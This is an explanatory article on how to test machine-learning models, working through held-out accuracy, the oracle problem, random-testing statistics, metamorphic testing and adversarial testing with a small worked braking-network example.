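# Choosing test methods for machine-learning models: metamorphic testing, adversarial testing, formal verification and coverage

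## What a test of a machine-learning model has to settle

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs match the examples well enough, so no programmer writes the rules it follows, as they would for ordinary software. To check whether the model works on new examples, developers hold some back from training and measure the share it gets right, called its accuracy on held-out data. Further testing is worthwhile only if developers learn enough beyond this baseline to justify the effort.

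The word "testing" is used in two senses. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, observe that machine-learning researchers test a model to estimate and improve its predictive accuracy, while software engineers test a system to see whether it behaves as required, including whether it is robust and reliable. The engineers' sense is the one that matters for a brake controller. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) also use it in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers. They look for any imperfection in the data, the training code or the software framework that makes actual behaviour differ from required behaviour. For a tester, a fault is model behaviour that breaks a requirement on some input that matters.

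### Where held-out accuracy stops

Every held-out example needs a correct answer, or label, and usually a person has to supply it. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, notes that companies often buy labels from outside firms, which can be expensive, and that labels can be ambiguous. If a photograph of a bucket of oranges is labeled "bucket", a model that answers "oranges" is marked wrong even though its answer is sensible.

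Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases in the sample. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester collects 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures and measures (900 × 95 + 100 × 85) / 1,000 = 94%. A colleague with 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86%. Both results are correct for their samples, but Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, and on that mix the same classifier scores 90.7%. Testers who know the true mix can reweight their results. For a train or a car, however, they would need the frequencies of weather, track layouts, obstacles and other conditions across the whole operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work), which are hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues add that test data usually fail to represent future data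 fully, which is one of their reasons for continuing to test after deployment.

An average failure rate can hide a group that faces more than the permitted risk. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that is allowed to miss a person on the railway track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. With equal numbers of each, the average is about one in 100 million, so the detector roughly meets the requirement even though dark-skinned people face twice the permitted risk. Stating the requirement separately for each group fixes this, but each group then needs its own sufficiently large sample.

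### A braking network small enough to check by hand

Consider a toy controller that decides whether a vehicle should brake. Its inputs are the distance *d* to the obstacle ahead and the closing speed *v*, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. It computes

h1 = max(0, v − d)

h2 = max(0, d + v − 1)

y = h1 − 4·h2 − 0.1

and the system brakes when y is above 0. The quantities h1 and h2 are neurons of a very common kind: each passes on a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and gives 0 otherwise. Large image classifiers use the same ingredient in far greater numbers.

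The system must brake whenever *d* is at most 0.2 and *v* is at least 0.5, that is, whenever the obstacle is close and approaching fast. This is a specification, a precise statement of what the output must satisfy for every input in a stated region. At d = 0.1 and v = 0.6, h1 is 0.5, h2 is 0 and y is 0.4, so the system brakes and the network meets the specification. At d = 0.2 and v = 1, h1 is 0.8 and h2 is 0.2, so y = 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.1 and the vehicle drives on at top speed, which violates the specification.

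A little algebra gives the full extent of the fault. Inside the region v − d is never below 0.3, so h1 always equals v − d. Where d + v is at most 1, h2 is 0 and y = v − d − 0.1, which is at least 0.2, so the system brakes. Where d + v exceeds 1,

y = (v − d) − 4(d + v − 1) − 0.1 = 3.9 − 5d − 3v,

and the system fails to brake when 5d + 3v reaches 3.9. That line cuts off one corner of the region. It meets the edge v = 1 at d = 0.18 and the edge d = 0.2 at v = 0.967 (exactly 29/30), leaving a triangle with sides of 0.02 and 1/30 and an area of 1/3,000. The whole region has an area of 0.2 × 0.5 = 1/10. The corner therefore fills 1/300 of it, and a large test set drawn evenly from the region would put the network's accuracy there at about 99.7%.

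### Who decides what the right answer is

The braking network's specification determines whether the output is correct for every input in the region, so a script can mark the tests. It doesn't cover inputs outside the region, so somebody would have to decide, for example, whether the system should brake at d = 0.3 and v = 0.9.

A test oracle is whatever decides whether the output on a test input is right, and the difficulty of getting one is called the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, classify the known ways of getting one. A tester may have a formal specification, as here. Without one, the tester may derive an oracle from, for example, an earlier version of the program or a known relationship between outputs, or rely on obvious signs of trouble such as a crash. When none of this is enough, a human checks the outputs, and the effort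 this takes often limits the testing. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, only 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle.

Machine-learning models are especially hard to test automatically because people train them for tasks whose rules they cannot write down, such as telling a pedestrian from a shadow. Without the rule, they cannot write a program to mark the model's answers either. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes an exception, in which language models explain decisions in a formally described system. A model checker, a program that computes exact properties of such systems, provides the right answers. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) covers a simpler method for data sets of deliberately wrong answers. If a fixed procedure makes each wrong answer by altering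 a good one, a script can easily check the relation between the two. No such check exists for an individual item when a language model writes the wrong answers freely, and faulty items get through.

A language model can also serve as an oracle, as Mughal (2026) describes in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, or write the oracle for another program. This saves labour, but testers then need a reason to trust the model. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out that every test run uses an oracle but none checks it, so the oracle's own faults go unnoticed. The study therefore plants faults in the oracle deliberately and checks whether they are detected. Hand-made labels probably deserve the same suspicion.

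### How many random tests are enough

With an oracle in hand, the simplest further method is random testing: draw inputs at random, run the model, mark the outputs. Suppose a tester draws inputs for the braking network uniformly from the region that the specification covers. Each draw lands in the faulty corner with probability 1/300 and misses it with probability 299/300. If the draws are independent, all *n* of them miss with probability (299/300)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, that number must fall to 0.05 or below:

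n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(299/300) = 2.9957 / 0.0033389 ≈ 897.2

So the tester needs 898 tests. A hundred tests would miss the fault about 72% of the time. A tester who drew from the whole square of possible inputs instead of concentrating on the region where braking is compulsory would need almost 9,000.

That calculation requires the size of the faulty corner, which a real tester doesn't know. More often, a tester has run *n* independent tests without a failure and wants to know how high the failure rate *p* could still be. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of *n* clean tests satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *p* is close to 3/n. This approximate upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is called the rule of three. For 898 clean tests, the bound is about 1 in 299, which agrees with the calculation above.

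Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took the rule from the statistician Hanley and presented it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. They recommend it for *n* above 30, though even at 20 it gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on the rate of such events ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

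The rule has two conditions that are easy to break when testing models. The tests have to be independent, and a thousand consecutive frames from one drive are far from a thousand independent tests. The bound also holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. If real vehicles travel near top speed more often than uniformly sampled tests assume, 898 such tests without a failure do not give that bound on how often the vehicles will fail to brake.

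Showing that a model meets Wiesbrock's limit of one miss in 100 million would take about 300 million tests without a failure for each group of people. Requiring zero failures can also reject good models. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000, then 3,000 tests without a failure would establish that a model meets it. But a model that fails at half that rate has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. A test plan can allow some failures instead. By Wiesbrock's sample-size formula, a plan with a 5% risk of rejecting this model and a 5% risk of passing one that fails at exactly the limit needs roughly 31,500 tests.

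### Finding a fault and proving that there is none

One bad output proves that a model has a fault, but untested inputs may still reveal faults however many tests the model passes. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, Edsger Dijkstra called testing a very effective way to show the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence", and recommended proving programs correct.

Hillel Wayne points out an exception to the maxim in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*: if a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them is a proof. Suppose the sensors of the braking system report *d* and *v* only in steps of 0.01. The region then holds 21 × 51 = 1,071 possible readings, and a tester can run them all and find that seven fail. This is infeasible for images, because a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel can take about 10^1888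 forms.

A proof, however, can cover infinitely many inputs without checking each one, which no test suite can do. One example is the part of the braking region where *d* is at most 0.17. Where *d* + *v* is at most 1, *y* = *v* − *d* − 0.1 is at least 0.23. Where *d* + *v* exceeds 1, *y* = 3.9 − 5*d* − 3*v* is at least 3.9 − 0.85 − 3 = 0.05. So the system always brakes in this part of the region.

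This was easy because the network is small and its specification is written in terms of its inputs. Nobody can write "every picture that contains a pedestrian" as a set of inequalities on pixels, so testers usually use a local requirement instead. They take one picture whose label is known and require the model to give the same answer across a perturbation set, meaning all the altered versions of the input that a test or proof considers. For the braking network, the perturbation set around a reading might be every reading with d and v each within 0.01 of the original values. At d = 0.18 and v = 0.98, y is 0.06 and the system brakes. The set around that reading includes d = 0.19 and v = 0.99, where y is −0.02 and the system doesn't brake, so the network fails the requirement. A local requirement is much easier to write than a global one, but it covers only inputs near the ones the tester started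 from.

### An attacker or the environment

How much a fault matters depends on where the inputs come from. Wiesbrock argues that a single counterexample does not show that a model is defective, since counterexamples can probably always be found, and that a model with one error in 10,000 cases may be quite satisfactory. This seems right for a model that sorts holiday photographs. Rain, glare and worn sensors cause failures by chance, so it makes sense to measure how often failures occur and how much harm each one does. But even a low failure rate can be too high. At 1 failure in 300, a fleet that meets 10,000 close, fast obstacles a day would fail to brake about 33 times a day.

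The argument fails when somebody is looking for the failures. An attacker who can shift the sensor readings by 0.01 can move them from d = 0.18 and v = 0.98 into the faulty corner, however rarely a random draw lands there. Random tests provide little evidence of whether such a shift is possible, even if they all pass. The tester needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and then has to search for failures as the attacker would.

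Four families of methods go beyond held-out accuracy and random testing. They differ in what the tester must supply and in how much a result shows about the model.

- For metamorphic testing the tester supplies a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way: a higher closing speed at the same distance, say, should never turn the brakes off. If the rule is a genuine requirement, a violation shows a fault without anyone knowing the right answer for either input, while a pass shows only that the outputs fit together.
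- For adversarial testing the tester supplies a threat model and a perturbation set, and an algorithm searches the set for an input on which the model errs. A hit demonstrates a fault within the attacker's reach, while a search that comes back empty supports only the claim that this search, with this much computing time, found nothing.
- For formal verification the tester supplies a mathematical specification and usually the network's internal weights, and a program reasons about all the inputs in the region together. A finished proof supports the claim that no input in the region breaks the specification, and it has no bearing on requirements that the specification leaves out.
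- For coverage measurement the tester chooses a list of things that a test suite should exercise, such as the network's neurons, and counts the share that the suite does exercise. The figure describes how widely the tests range over that list, and by itself it supports no claim that any output was right.

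## Metamorphic testing, for models without known right answers

Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs on related inputs. It began with ordinary software. Testers usually set a test aside once the program passes it. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) suggested using passed tests to build new ones, on the assumption that the program still has a bug that the passed tests did not reveal.

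One example from Chen and colleagues is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large and the program gives a length of 34 for the route from c to a, nobody can easily confirm the answer. But if every link works in both directions, the route from a to c must also have length 34. And if the route passes through b, the lengths from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. A tester can expose a bug that Chen and colleagues wrote into the program by running these extra cases.

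Later papers often use the sine function instead. In *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a program returns 0.4695 for the sine of 28 degrees. Most people can't tell whether those digits are right, but the sine repeats every 360 degrees, so the program should return the same number for 388 degrees.

Each test follows the same steps. The tester runs the program on a source input x, applies a transformation to get a follow-up input x′, runs the program on x′ and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

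R_in(x, x′) ⇒ R_out(f(x), f(x′))

For the sine, R_in is x′ = x + 360° and R_out is f(x′) = f(x). The program violates the relation when R_in holds and R_out doesn't. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition in which the follow-up input may also depend on the source output. The route example requires this wider definition because the tester learns from the source output that the route passes through b.

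A violation doesn't show which output is wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of a faulty program that solves a set of linear equations correctly but reports no solution after a tester swaps two of them. A tester who only substituted the first solution back into the equations would have found it correct and missed the bug.

### Kinds of relation

Most metamorphic relations for machine learning require the output to stay the same when the input changes. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether one sentence about a man followed from another, and it correctly answered that the first sentence did not settle whether the second was true. When they paraphrased the input, GPT-4 answered that the second sentence did follow.

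Other relations specify how the output must change. If someone doubles every number in a list, the standard deviation must double too. If a developer swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training data and retrains a classifier, its predictions should swap as well.

Sometimes the tester knows only that an edit to the input should change the answer. Jung and Chang (2026), in *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, edited mathematical word problems in two ways. The first kind of edit added a redundant clause, which should not change the answer. The second altered a condition, for instance by reversing a comparison, which should normally change it. A model that ignores the problem and repeats a memorised answer always passes the first test, so only the second can expose it. In their evaluation, however, the second kind of edit did little to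 improve the detection of wrong answers.

A relation may also require the output to move in one direction. Adding a filter to a search, for example, should never increase the number of results. In *MTGP*'s (2023) example, a filter on Google Scholar cuts them from 246,000 to 6,650. *From Principles to Practice* (2026) tests whether the output of a model that analyses satellite images of farmland moves in one direction as a standard vegetation index rises. The model broke this rule in 47.2% of cases, even though its overall accuracy was good.

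Developers often use the same alterations for data augmentation, in which they add altered copies of training examples, usually with the original labels, to improve the model. A metamorphic tester alters inputs after training to look for faults, and doesn't need the labels. Using the same alterations for both weakens the test, because a low violation rate may show only that the model has learned those alterations. In the satellite study, the overall violation rate fell from 24.1% to 3.8% after the developers augmented the training data for two of the four relations and forced the outputs to obey a third. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence that the model improved in other ways.

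An adversarial tester searches for inputs on which the model errs, often using the model's gradients. A metamorphic tester usually chooses a transformation in advance and runs the model on whatever follow-up input it produces. But the two methods can overlap. In *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, Spieker and Gotlieb (2019) used the results of earlier tests to choose the transformation most likely to expose a fault in the model when applied to a given image.

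### The braking network without labels

The braking network violates the relation that a higher closing speed never turns the brakes off. At d = 0.2, the system brakes at v = 0.95, where y is 0.05, but not at v = 1. The tester can detect this violation without a label for either reading.

The relation can also reveal errors in cases the specification doesn't cover. Nobody has decided whether the system should brake at d = 0.3 and v = 0.9, and it doesn't brake there. But it does brake at d = 0.3 and v = 0.7, where y is 0.3. This violates the relation, so at least one of the two decisions must be wrong.

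The choice of follow-up input affects how quickly the tester finds the fault. Suppose the tester draws source readings at random from the region where braking is compulsory and raises the speed to 1 for each follow-up. The follow-up fails whenever *d* is at least 0.18, which is true of a tenth of the source readings. The system brakes at nearly all of those source readings, so 1/10 − 1/300 = 29/300 of the pairs violate the relation. Thirty pairs, or 60 runs, therefore give a 95% chance of at least one violation, compared with 898 runs for random testing. If the tester instead picks a random speed between the source speed and 1, only about 1 pair in 94 violates the relation. The gain comes from testing at top speed, so a tester who uses the specification as an oracle could get it too.

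Testing the score *y* as well as the decision can reveal a change before the decision flips, but it can also flag inputs where the decision is correct. The stricter relation would be that *y* never falls as speed rises, but *y* does fall where d + v exceeds 1, because there y = 3.9 − 5d − 3v. Within the region where braking is compulsory, this happens in a triangle with two sides of 0.2 and an area of 0.02, which is 20% of the region. The system makes the wrong decision in only one-sixtieth of that triangle.

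Now suppose a developer repairs the network by changing the weight 4 to 3. Where d + v exceeds 1, the score becomes y = 2.9 − 4d − 2v, which is never below 0.1 in the region, so the system always brakes when it must. But y still falls as speed rises in the same 20% of the region. These violations are false alarms, because the model meets its requirement. The relation about decisions is still useful after the repair, because it exposes a fault outside the region. At d = 0.3, the repaired network brakes at v = 0.7 but not at v = 0.9.

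False alarms waste time because somebody has to examine each violation, a task called triage. If triage takes five minutes per violation, finding a fault takes five minutes when every violation is a fault, but an average of five hours when only 1 in 60 is. People who spend hours on false alarms may also start to dismiss real faults.

### Bugs in the code that trains the model

Bugs in the training code can make a model faulty. To look for them, testers change the training data in a way that should have a predictable effect, retrain the model and compare the predictions from before and after. *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) was an early attempt to classify these relations between changes in the data and their expected effects.

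In *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) used 11 metamorphic relations and randomly generated data to test two classifiers in Weka, a widely used open-source machine-learning package. The first, k-nearest neighbours, takes a vote among the labels of the *k* training examples closest to a new example. The second, naive Bayes, estimates the probability of each class from the example's individual attributes.

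Weka's naive Bayes code violated relations that a correct implementation must satisfy. It rounded measurements coarsely, so rescaling all the data could change a prediction. It also gave some probability to classes that never occurred in the training data, and sometimes predicted one of them. Xie and colleagues treat this as a defect, but it results from adding one to each class count, a common statistical technique that Weka's developers could reasonably have called a design choice.

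To measure how many bugs the method finds, Xie and colleagues also planted small errors in the code and ran 300 random source inputs. The relations exposed 19 of 24 planted bugs in the nearest-neighbour code and 20 of 26 in the naive Bayes code. One of these bugs was in the calculation of the distance between two examples, where each attribute's contribution overwrote the previous total instead of adding to it. On data with clearly separated classes, the faulty program misclassified only 1.55% of held-out examples, compared with 0.06% for the original, so few developers would have suspected a bug. But reordering the attributes changed some of its predictions, which can't happen in a correct program. The relations also exposed all five of the planted naive Bayes bugs that had practically no effect on held-out accuracy.

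Other studies have reported both high and low detection rates. Dwarakanath, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, caught 71% of the bugs planted in two image classifiers. Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, point out that this experiment used only 22 bugs. They retested Weka's nearest-neighbour code with 709 planted bugs, using much the same relations as Xie and colleagues, and caught 105 of the bugs (14.8%).

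Saha and Kanewala attribute the drop to the narrow choice of bugs in the earlier experiment. Fewer tests may also have contributed, since in at least part of their work they used ten source inputs for each relation instead of 300. One of the nearest-neighbour bugs that Xie and colleagues caught violated even its most sensitive relation in only 4.67% of pairs, so ten pairs would miss such a bug about 62% of the time. Still, Saha and Kanewala's larger sample of bugs is a reason not to expect a detection rate near 80%.

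A violation doesn't show where the bug is. Zhang and colleagues note that errors can grow or shrink as they pass between the data, the training code and the software framework, so developers may need to investigate all three.

### Tests of language models

Cho and colleagues ran the largest experiment on language models. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. The tasks were answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the connection between two people or things in a text. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which newer models have since overtaken. With 1,000 source inputs per task, they ran 561,267 test groups, each made up of a source input and its follow-up.

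The models violated the relation in 18% of the groups. GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest at 21%. The rate varied much more between relations, from practically 0% to 80%. The relation with the 80% rate swaps two entities whose connection runs one way, such as a singer and a song, and the model should then name the reverse connection.

Cho and colleagues examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. They sampled three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so 62% isn't necessarily the share among all 99,099 violations. Earlier studies of language software reported false-alarm rates between 0% and 57%, depending on the task and the relation.

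The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that altered the text too much or too little. For example, one relation requires the answer to stay the same after a spelling mistake is introduced, but the transformation turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise either. Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. Cho and colleagues used a program that scores how similar two texts are, and it often failed to recognise that two ways of saying the answer was unknown meant the same thing. This caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. Such problems were rarer in the sentiment task, where the output is a number, and absent in the inference task, where the model chooses among three fixed answers.

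Running a test again doesn't reliably separate faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran every violating group nine more times, and 28% of the groups failed in all ten runs. Among the violations they had examined by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed every time. This rose to 46% for false alarms caused by a bad transformation, because the badly altered text stays the same in every run. Checking a sample of transformed texts before running the model is more useful.

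The relations also missed many errors in this experiment. The source texts came from labeled data sets, so Cho and colleagues could compare the relations with the labels. In about 27% of the groups, the model satisfied the relation although its source answer didn't match the label. In the inference task, where the comparison is exact, the source answer was wrong in about 29% of the task's groups, and in 23% it was wrong but the relation still held. The relations therefore missed roughly four out of five wrong source answers. About 11% of all groups violated the relation although the source answer was right. Some of these violations are false alarms, but others are faults on the follow-up input that the labels could not have revealed.

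### Finding, checking and ordering relations

Relations usually come from people who know the subject. A radiologist knows which changes to an image don't affect the diagnosis, and a programmer knows that the order of the columns shouldn't matter to a nearest-neighbour classifier. Catalogues such as the one by Cho and colleagues provide candidates, but a relation that suits one task may not suit another. For example, replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about a building should leave the answer unchanged, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may properly raise the sentiment score. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) adds that the tester must also find inputs to which the relation applies.

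To validate a relation, the tester has to ask whether a correct model could violate it. Xie and colleagues considered the relation that a prediction should stay the same after the tester deletes every training example of a class the classifier did not predict. A correct nearest-neighbour classifier can violate this relation. Suppose k = 7 and the nearest neighbours are three examples of class A, two of B and two of C, so the classifier predicts A. After the tester deletes class B, the next two nearest examples replace the deleted neighbours. If both belong to C, the vote is four to three for C, and the classifier correctly changes its prediction. With k = 1 this can't happen, so the relation is valid there. To count bugs, Xie and colleagues used only relations that a correct program must satisfy. They used the others to learn where the program behaves differently from what users expect.

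Testers rarely have time to check every relation on every input. Even for the sine function, each source input has infinitely many follow-up inputs, since adding any multiple of 360 degrees leaves the sine unchanged. *PSALM* (2025) describes a way to sample source inputs and test groups systematically, which finds more faults than choosing them at random. Spieker and Gotlieb instead use a learning algorithm that receives a description of each image, picks a relation, and gets a reward when the test exposes a fault. It occasionally tries other relations, in case the model has changed. Their method makes most sense when developers test every new version of a model under a time limit.

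The order in which relations are tested matters most when each test requires training a model. Srinivasan and Kanewala (2022), in *Data Diversity based Metamorphic Relation Prioritization*, first run the relations that change the training data most, by measures such as the spread of the values. On four machine-learning programs with planted bugs, this reduced the average time to detect a bug by up to 29% compared with a random order. However, reordering the columns doesn't change the spread, so that measure would put this relation last, even though it caught 14 of the 26 naive Bayes bugs in the experiment by Xie and colleagues.

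### Judging whether there are enough relations

Testers can't list every property that a correct program must have, so they can't measure what share of those properties a set of relations covers. Fu and colleagues propose a relative standard. The source inputs must satisfy an existing coverage criterion, and the tester must apply at least *k* relations to each input, each with a different form of output relation. Ten paraphrasing relations that all require the answer to stay the same would count as one form. In experiments on seven programs, test suites that scored higher on this measure usually detected more faults. The tester still has to choose *k*, and a suite can score high even if some of its relations are false.

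Srinivasan and Kanewala use planted bugs to decide how many metamorphic relations to include. They add relations one at a time and stop when the next one raises the share of planted bugs caught by less than a threshold, either 5% or 2.5%. This avoids redundant relations, but if the planted bugs don't resemble real ones, as Saha and Kanewala suspect of the earlier Weka experiment, the gains may fall below the threshold while many real bugs remain undetected.

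### When the method repays its cost

Metamorphic testing is most worthwhile when unlabeled inputs are plentiful, labels are expensive, a script can apply the transformation exactly, and the outputs are easy to compare. Classifiers and numerical models often meet these conditions. Each test needs at least two runs of the model instead of one, but this usually costs much less than paying a person for a label. Testing relations on training data takes more computation, because the model must be trained on both the original and the transformed data, but it can reveal coding errors that don't show up in held-out accuracy.

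Metamorphic testing also suits comparisons between versions of a model. Cho and colleagues suggest running the same tests after each change and investigating when the violation rate rises sharply. A moderate number of false alarms does less harm in these comparisons, since many of them will occur in both versions.

Metamorphic testing can help a deployed system decide which answers to withhold. Jung and Chang combined their edited problems with a vote among repeated answers. The accuracy of the answers the system gave rose from 69.5% to 85.8%, and the number of correct answers did not fall. The system had to generate an average of 4.34 answers per problem, and the designers still needed labeled problems beforehand to fit the score.

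Metamorphic testing yields little for the effort when no relation is trustworthy. In open-ended writing, for example, a question and its paraphrase may get quite different answers that are both good, so people would have to judge most of the violations. If they have to read that many answers, they may learn more by labeling a random sample.

The method also fails when the model is wrong in the same way on both inputs. At d = 0.2, the braking network fails to brake at both v = 0.98 and v = 1, so this pair satisfies the relation about decisions. A network whose score was always −1 would never brake but would satisfy both braking relations on every pair of readings.

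## Adversarial testing and the threat model behind it

In adversarial testing, an algorithm tries permitted changes to an input, using the model's responses to choose the next one. This lets it find faults that random changes would almost never reveal. An altered input that makes the model err is called an adversarial example.

Adversarial examples are older than today's image classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces adversarial examples for spam filters back to 2004. In 2013, two research teams independently found an efficient way to construct them for neural networks.

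### What a threat model contains

An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs or extract private information from it. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "evasion" for attacks that cause wrong outputs by altering the inputs to a finished model, and most adversarial testing is for attacks of this kind. Attackers who can change the training data, the weights or the source code can do other kinds of damage, which require other tests.

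The threat model also covers what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the weights and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and can only submit inputs and read outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the network's design but not its weights. Few real attackers know everything, but a tester who assumes they do doesn't have to rely on the weights staying secret.

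The threat model defines which changes the attacker can make. For images, testers usually limit the size of the change. An ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on a 0–255 scale. An ℓ2 bound limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an ℓ0 bound limits how many pixels can change.

A robustness figure cannot be interpreted without these details, as the braking network shows. Suppose readings are drawn uniformly from the region where braking is compulsory, and an attacker can shift them only within that region. The network is small enough that we can calculate exactly how often the vehicle still brakes whatever the attacker does.

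| What the attacker can shift | Largest shift | Readings at which the vehicle always brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 99.7% |
| Distance and speed | 0.01 | 99.0% |
| Distance and speed | 0.05 | 94.5% |
| Distance and speed | 0.1 | 84.3% |
| Speed only | 0.1 | 97.7% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise this network as 84.3% or 97.7% robust to shifts of 0.1.

### Projected gradient descent

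For larger networks, testers estimate robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under attack, by running an attack on each input. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat as an optimisation problem. Let L(θ, x, c) be the loss, a number that grows as the output of a model with weights θ moves away from the correct answer c for the input x. The attacker looks for the change δ in the perturbation set S that makes the loss as large as possible:

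maximise L(θ, x + δ, c) over all δ in S

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input, one step at a time:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, c)) )

1. The search starts at the original input or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each number in the input, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
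3. Each number moves by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The sign function discards the size of the gradient and keeps only its direction.
4. If the result lies outside the perturbation set, the projection Π moves it to the nearest point inside. For an ℓ∞ bound, this just means cutting each number off at its limit.
5. The search repeats the last three steps until the model errs or the steps run out.

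The name includes "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single such step.

For the braking network, the perturbation set is the whole region where braking is compulsory, and the loss is −y, so raising the loss lowers the braking score. At d = 0.1 and v = 0.95, the score is y = 3.9 − 5d − 3v = 0.55, so raising either reading lowers it. A signed step of 0.1 leads to d = 0.2 and v = 1.05, and the projection cuts the speed back to 1. There y is −0.1 and the vehicle doesn't brake, so the search has found the fault in one step.

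The same search fails when it starts from d = 0.1 and v = 0.6. The neuron h2, which causes the fault, is 0 there and stays 0 under any tiny change, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The score there is y = v − d − 0.1, so the search lowers it by raising the distance and reducing the speed. One step reaches d = 0.2 and v = 0.5, where y is 0.2. Every further step leaves the region and the projection returns it to the same corner, so the search stops at the opposite end of the speed range from the fault.

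PGD is therefore a falsifier: it searches for a violation, but finding none proves nothing. Restarting from several random points improves the chance of finding one. In the braking region, the search reaches the fault from every start where d + v exceeds 1, and from no others. These starts make up 20% of the region, so fourteen random starts give a 95% chance of at least one success, since 0.8^14 is about 0.04. With two steps per start, this takes about 70 forward or backward passes through the network, compared with 898 tests for random testing.

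In practice, a tester doesn't know the 20% figure. If 14 starts all fail, the tester can put an upper limit on the share of starts from which this search succeeds, but the fault may still exist.

Mądry and colleagues give some reason to expect better behaviour from larger networks. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjecture that no other attack based only on gradients will do much better, though they accept that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Restarts still made a difference in their tests, lowering a handwritten-digit network's accuracy from 91.8% against 100 steps from one start to 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

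### Attackers who see only outputs

An attacker who can read the model's scores can estimate the gradient without knowing the weights. At d = 0.1 and v = 0.95, the braking score is 0.55. Raising d to 0.11 lowers the score to 0.50, so the score falls by about 5 for each unit of distance. Changing each pixel of an image in turn would take too many queries, and much of the research has gone into reducing how many are needed.

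If the system returns only its final decision, the attacker can start from an input that produces the wrong answer and move it gradually towards the original input while keeping the answer wrong. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its weights, and submit the resulting examples to the real system. These examples often work because models trained for the same task tend to make related errors.

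Query limits may slow some adversarial attacks, but they don't help against an attacker who develops most of the attack on a substitute model.

### How weak attacks flatter a model

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training. They used CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With pixel changes of up to 8, its accuracy was 86.0% when the attacker built the examples on an ordinarily trained copy, 56.1% against a single gradient step and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. Only the attack changed, and a tester who had tried only the first one would have thought the network almost immune.

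A defence can also make gradients useless without removing the fault. Suppose a developer rounds both readings to two decimal places before they enter the braking network. A tiny change in a reading then almost never changes the score, so the gradient is 0 and PGD never leaves its starting point. The developer could report that the attack fails from every reading at which the vehicle brakes, even though seven of the 1,071 possible rounded readings in the region still cause a failure. A tester who ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient, but includes it when running the network, gets the same step as before and finds the fault.

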